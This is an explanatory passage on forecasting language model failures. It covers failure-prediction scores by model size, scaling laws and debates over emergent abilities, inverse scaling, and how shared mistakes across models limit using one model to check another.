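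To predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, the researchers trained a separate program for each model, using the demand ratings, a measure of how easily the answer could be guessed, and the model's past successes and failures. The average AUC-ROC was 0.84 on tasks like those used in training, 0.81 on tasks held out from training, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success directly from the text of each question matched the first score but reached only 0.79 and 0.69 on the other two.

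Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) discussed the results for individual models in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, an earlier version of the same work. These results are some of the most direct evidence on whether larger models fail less predictably.

| Model | Parameters | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.785 | 0.733 | 0.716 |
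| LLaMA 3.2 | 11 billion | 0.820 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 90 billion | 0.860 | 0.834 | 0.804 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 405 billion | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Qwen reasoning model | 1.5 billion | 0.781 | 0.757 | 0.705 |
| Qwen reasoning model | 32 billion | 0.841 | 0.812 | 0.703 |

In the LLaMA family, failures became easier to predict as models grew, even on new benchmarks. In the Qwen family, this was true on familiar and new tasks, but not on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, a larger reasoning model, the prediction score fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. The prediction method was therefore less dependable on new benchmarks for reasoning models than for the others.

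The comparison between sizes is not entirely fair to small models, because the collection has few questions easy enough to separate their successes from their failures. It also has too few very hard questions to test the strongest models fully.

Some of the predictor's success may come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o got 98.9% of questions right on a date arithmetic benchmark but only 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark. With differences this large, a predictor can score well overall without identifying which questions within a benchmark the model will get wrong. Still, it is useful to know beforehand that a model will probably do badly on a new type of question.

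### Smooth progress and sudden skills

Before a model exists, nobody can measure its abilities, so developers must extrapolate from smaller ones. They can often do this well for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. If it gives the correct next word a probability p, the loss for that word is −ln p. A common form of scaling law for the average loss is

L = E + A/N^α,

where N is the number of parameters, E is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and A and α are numbers fitted to smaller models. If α is 0.3, making a model ten times larger halves the part of the loss above E.

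A model's average loss can change smoothly even when one skill improves suddenly. Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and a larger model raises the probability of the right word in those places from 1% to 90%. The loss on those words falls by 4.5, but the average over all words falls by only 0.00045, which is too small to notice in the overall curve.

Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that on some tasks, models below a certain size did no better than chance, while larger ones succeeded. They called these abilities emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps in performance come from the way researchers score the answers.

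If a model has the same independent probability of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, a small, steady improvement in its accuracy per digit can look like a sudden improvement in its accuracy on whole answers.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A developer who counts correct digits could see smaller models improving even when they get almost no complete answers right. This makes the later jump in complete answers easier to forecast, though the jump still matters to users, who need the whole answer.

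This reply does not explain every case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that some breakthroughs persist when researchers change the score. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work and likewise finds that choosing scores carefully reduces the irregularity but does not remove it.

Chance during training can also produce a jump in scores. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with different random seeds can end up in two groups, one with a skill and one without. Suppose the skilled models score 90% and the others 25%, and the chance that a model has the skill rises gradually from 10% to 90% as models grow. The average score would rise smoothly from 31.5% to 83.5%. But a developer who trains only one model at each size would see scores near 25% or 90%, and luck would determine the size at which the skill first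 appeared. Training several models at each size would reveal the trend, but this is too expensive for the largest models.

### How often forecasts for single tasks work

Forecasters can try to predict a task score from the loss instead of directly from the number of parameters. Lourie and colleagues examined a common formula for this,

y = a × e^(cx) + b,

where y is the task score, x is the loss on text kept back from training, and the other three numbers are fitted to small models. They applied this approach to results on 46 tasks from an earlier set of experiments. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated too much or showed no clear trend.

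Other models and tasks could give a different figure, so the 39% is not a general success rate for forecasts. A trend can also disappear because researchers compare models that are too similar. Scores on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments, but the trend was easier to see in a second set that covered a wider range of losses.

Small details of an experiment can also change the result. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one set of experiments and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in several other ways. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on code instead of ordinary web text, the training data that had seemed better for one task became the worse choice. Someone forecasting a new model's performance therefore has to check the relationship for that task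 and setup.

A larger model's failures are easier to predict when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. This helps a developer who plans a larger version of an existing model, but not one who also plans to change the data.

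Snell and colleagues took another approach in 2024. They fine-tuned small models, giving them extra training on a task, to bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in larger models. Comparing how much fine-tuning different small models need can help predict the size at which a model will acquire the ability without fine-tuning. But the developer has to choose the task first, so this method cannot be used to predict a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

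### Failures that grow with size

Sometimes performance on a task gets worse as models improve at predicting text, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues collected examples in 2023. This pattern is a particular problem for developers who test only small models, because the failures are less common in those models than in larger ones.

The altered puzzles suggest one way this could happen. A very small model may not have memorized the original puzzle, so it would not repeat the original answer. A larger one may have memorized that answer and repeat it. A still more capable model may have memorized the puzzle but also detect that the numbers have changed. If so, accuracy would fall and then rise, which researchers call U-shaped scaling. Malek and colleagues did not test this with models that differed only in size, but the newer models in their experiments were generally better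 at detecting the change.

Inverse scaling can be predictable if it is steady. If errors rise from 10% to 15% and then 22% as models double in size, a developer has good reason to expect more errors after the next doubling. But that prediction will be wrong if the trend reverses in the next model, and results from smaller models cannot by themselves show whether it will.

### When different models make the same mistake

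The mistakes of other models can predict where a model will fail better than human intuition can. Kim et al. and Goel et al. separately found in 2025 that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, a failure in one capable model will become stronger evidence that others will fail in the same way.

The close variants in *Humanity's First Exam* show how useful such a warning could be. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three in that family, but different models often failed the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the prompt with the most failures accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. They failed it in 78 of 108 attempts,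 compared with 11 failed attempts on the other three prompts combined.

*RELIC* (2025) found similar agreement on a more abstract task, deciding whether a string of words followed a set of grammatical rules. Most models had difficulty with the same rules and strings. The two that differed most, GPT-4.1 nano and mini, were biased towards answering that a string followed the rules. A model with such an unusual bias can be a poor guide to where other models fail.

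Shared mistakes make one model less useful for checking another. For example, in a hypothetical older pair of models, each is wrong on 20% of questions, and the second repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes. In a hypothetical newer pair, each is wrong on 5% of questions, but the second repeats 70% of the first one's mistakes.

The newer pair is safer overall, since both models are wrong on the same question 3.5% of the time, down from 6%. The first model's mistakes are also easier to predict from the second's. When the second model is wrong, the first is 14 times as likely as usual to be wrong, compared with 1.5 times in the older pair. But the second model now correctly answers only 30% of the questions the first gets wrong, down from 70%.

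Agreement between models can be misleading. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families were nearly perfect on most questions but gave identical wrong answers to some of the hardest. A doctor who consulted all five might take their agreement as confirmation. The models may have learned from overlapping data or picked up the same misleading association, but the results cannot distinguish these explanations.

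Faulty answer keys can make good models look more similar than they are. If 1% of a test's official answers are wrong, two perfect models will both lose marks on those questions and seem to share all their mistakes. Faulty keys probably had little effect on *Humanity's First Exam*, where an audit by another language model flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct. The audit could still have missed errors that the checking model shared with the others.

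The same concern applies to the graders in OpenAI's deployment simulations. Kelly and colleagues had two models from different companies classify the causes of the failures they found, and the two models agreed 84% of the time. This agreement is good evidence that the classifications don't depend on one model's quirks, but weaker evidence that they are correct.

A less accurate checker may sometimes be more useful if it makes different mistakes. In 10,000 questions, the first model of the newer pair gets 500 wrong. Its accurate partner catches 150 of those mistakes and wrongly flags 150 correct answers. A checker that is wrong on 20% of questions, independently of the first model, would catch 400 mistakes but wrongly flag 1,900 correct answers. The better checker depends on how much harm a missed mistake does compared with the time needed to investigate a false alarm.
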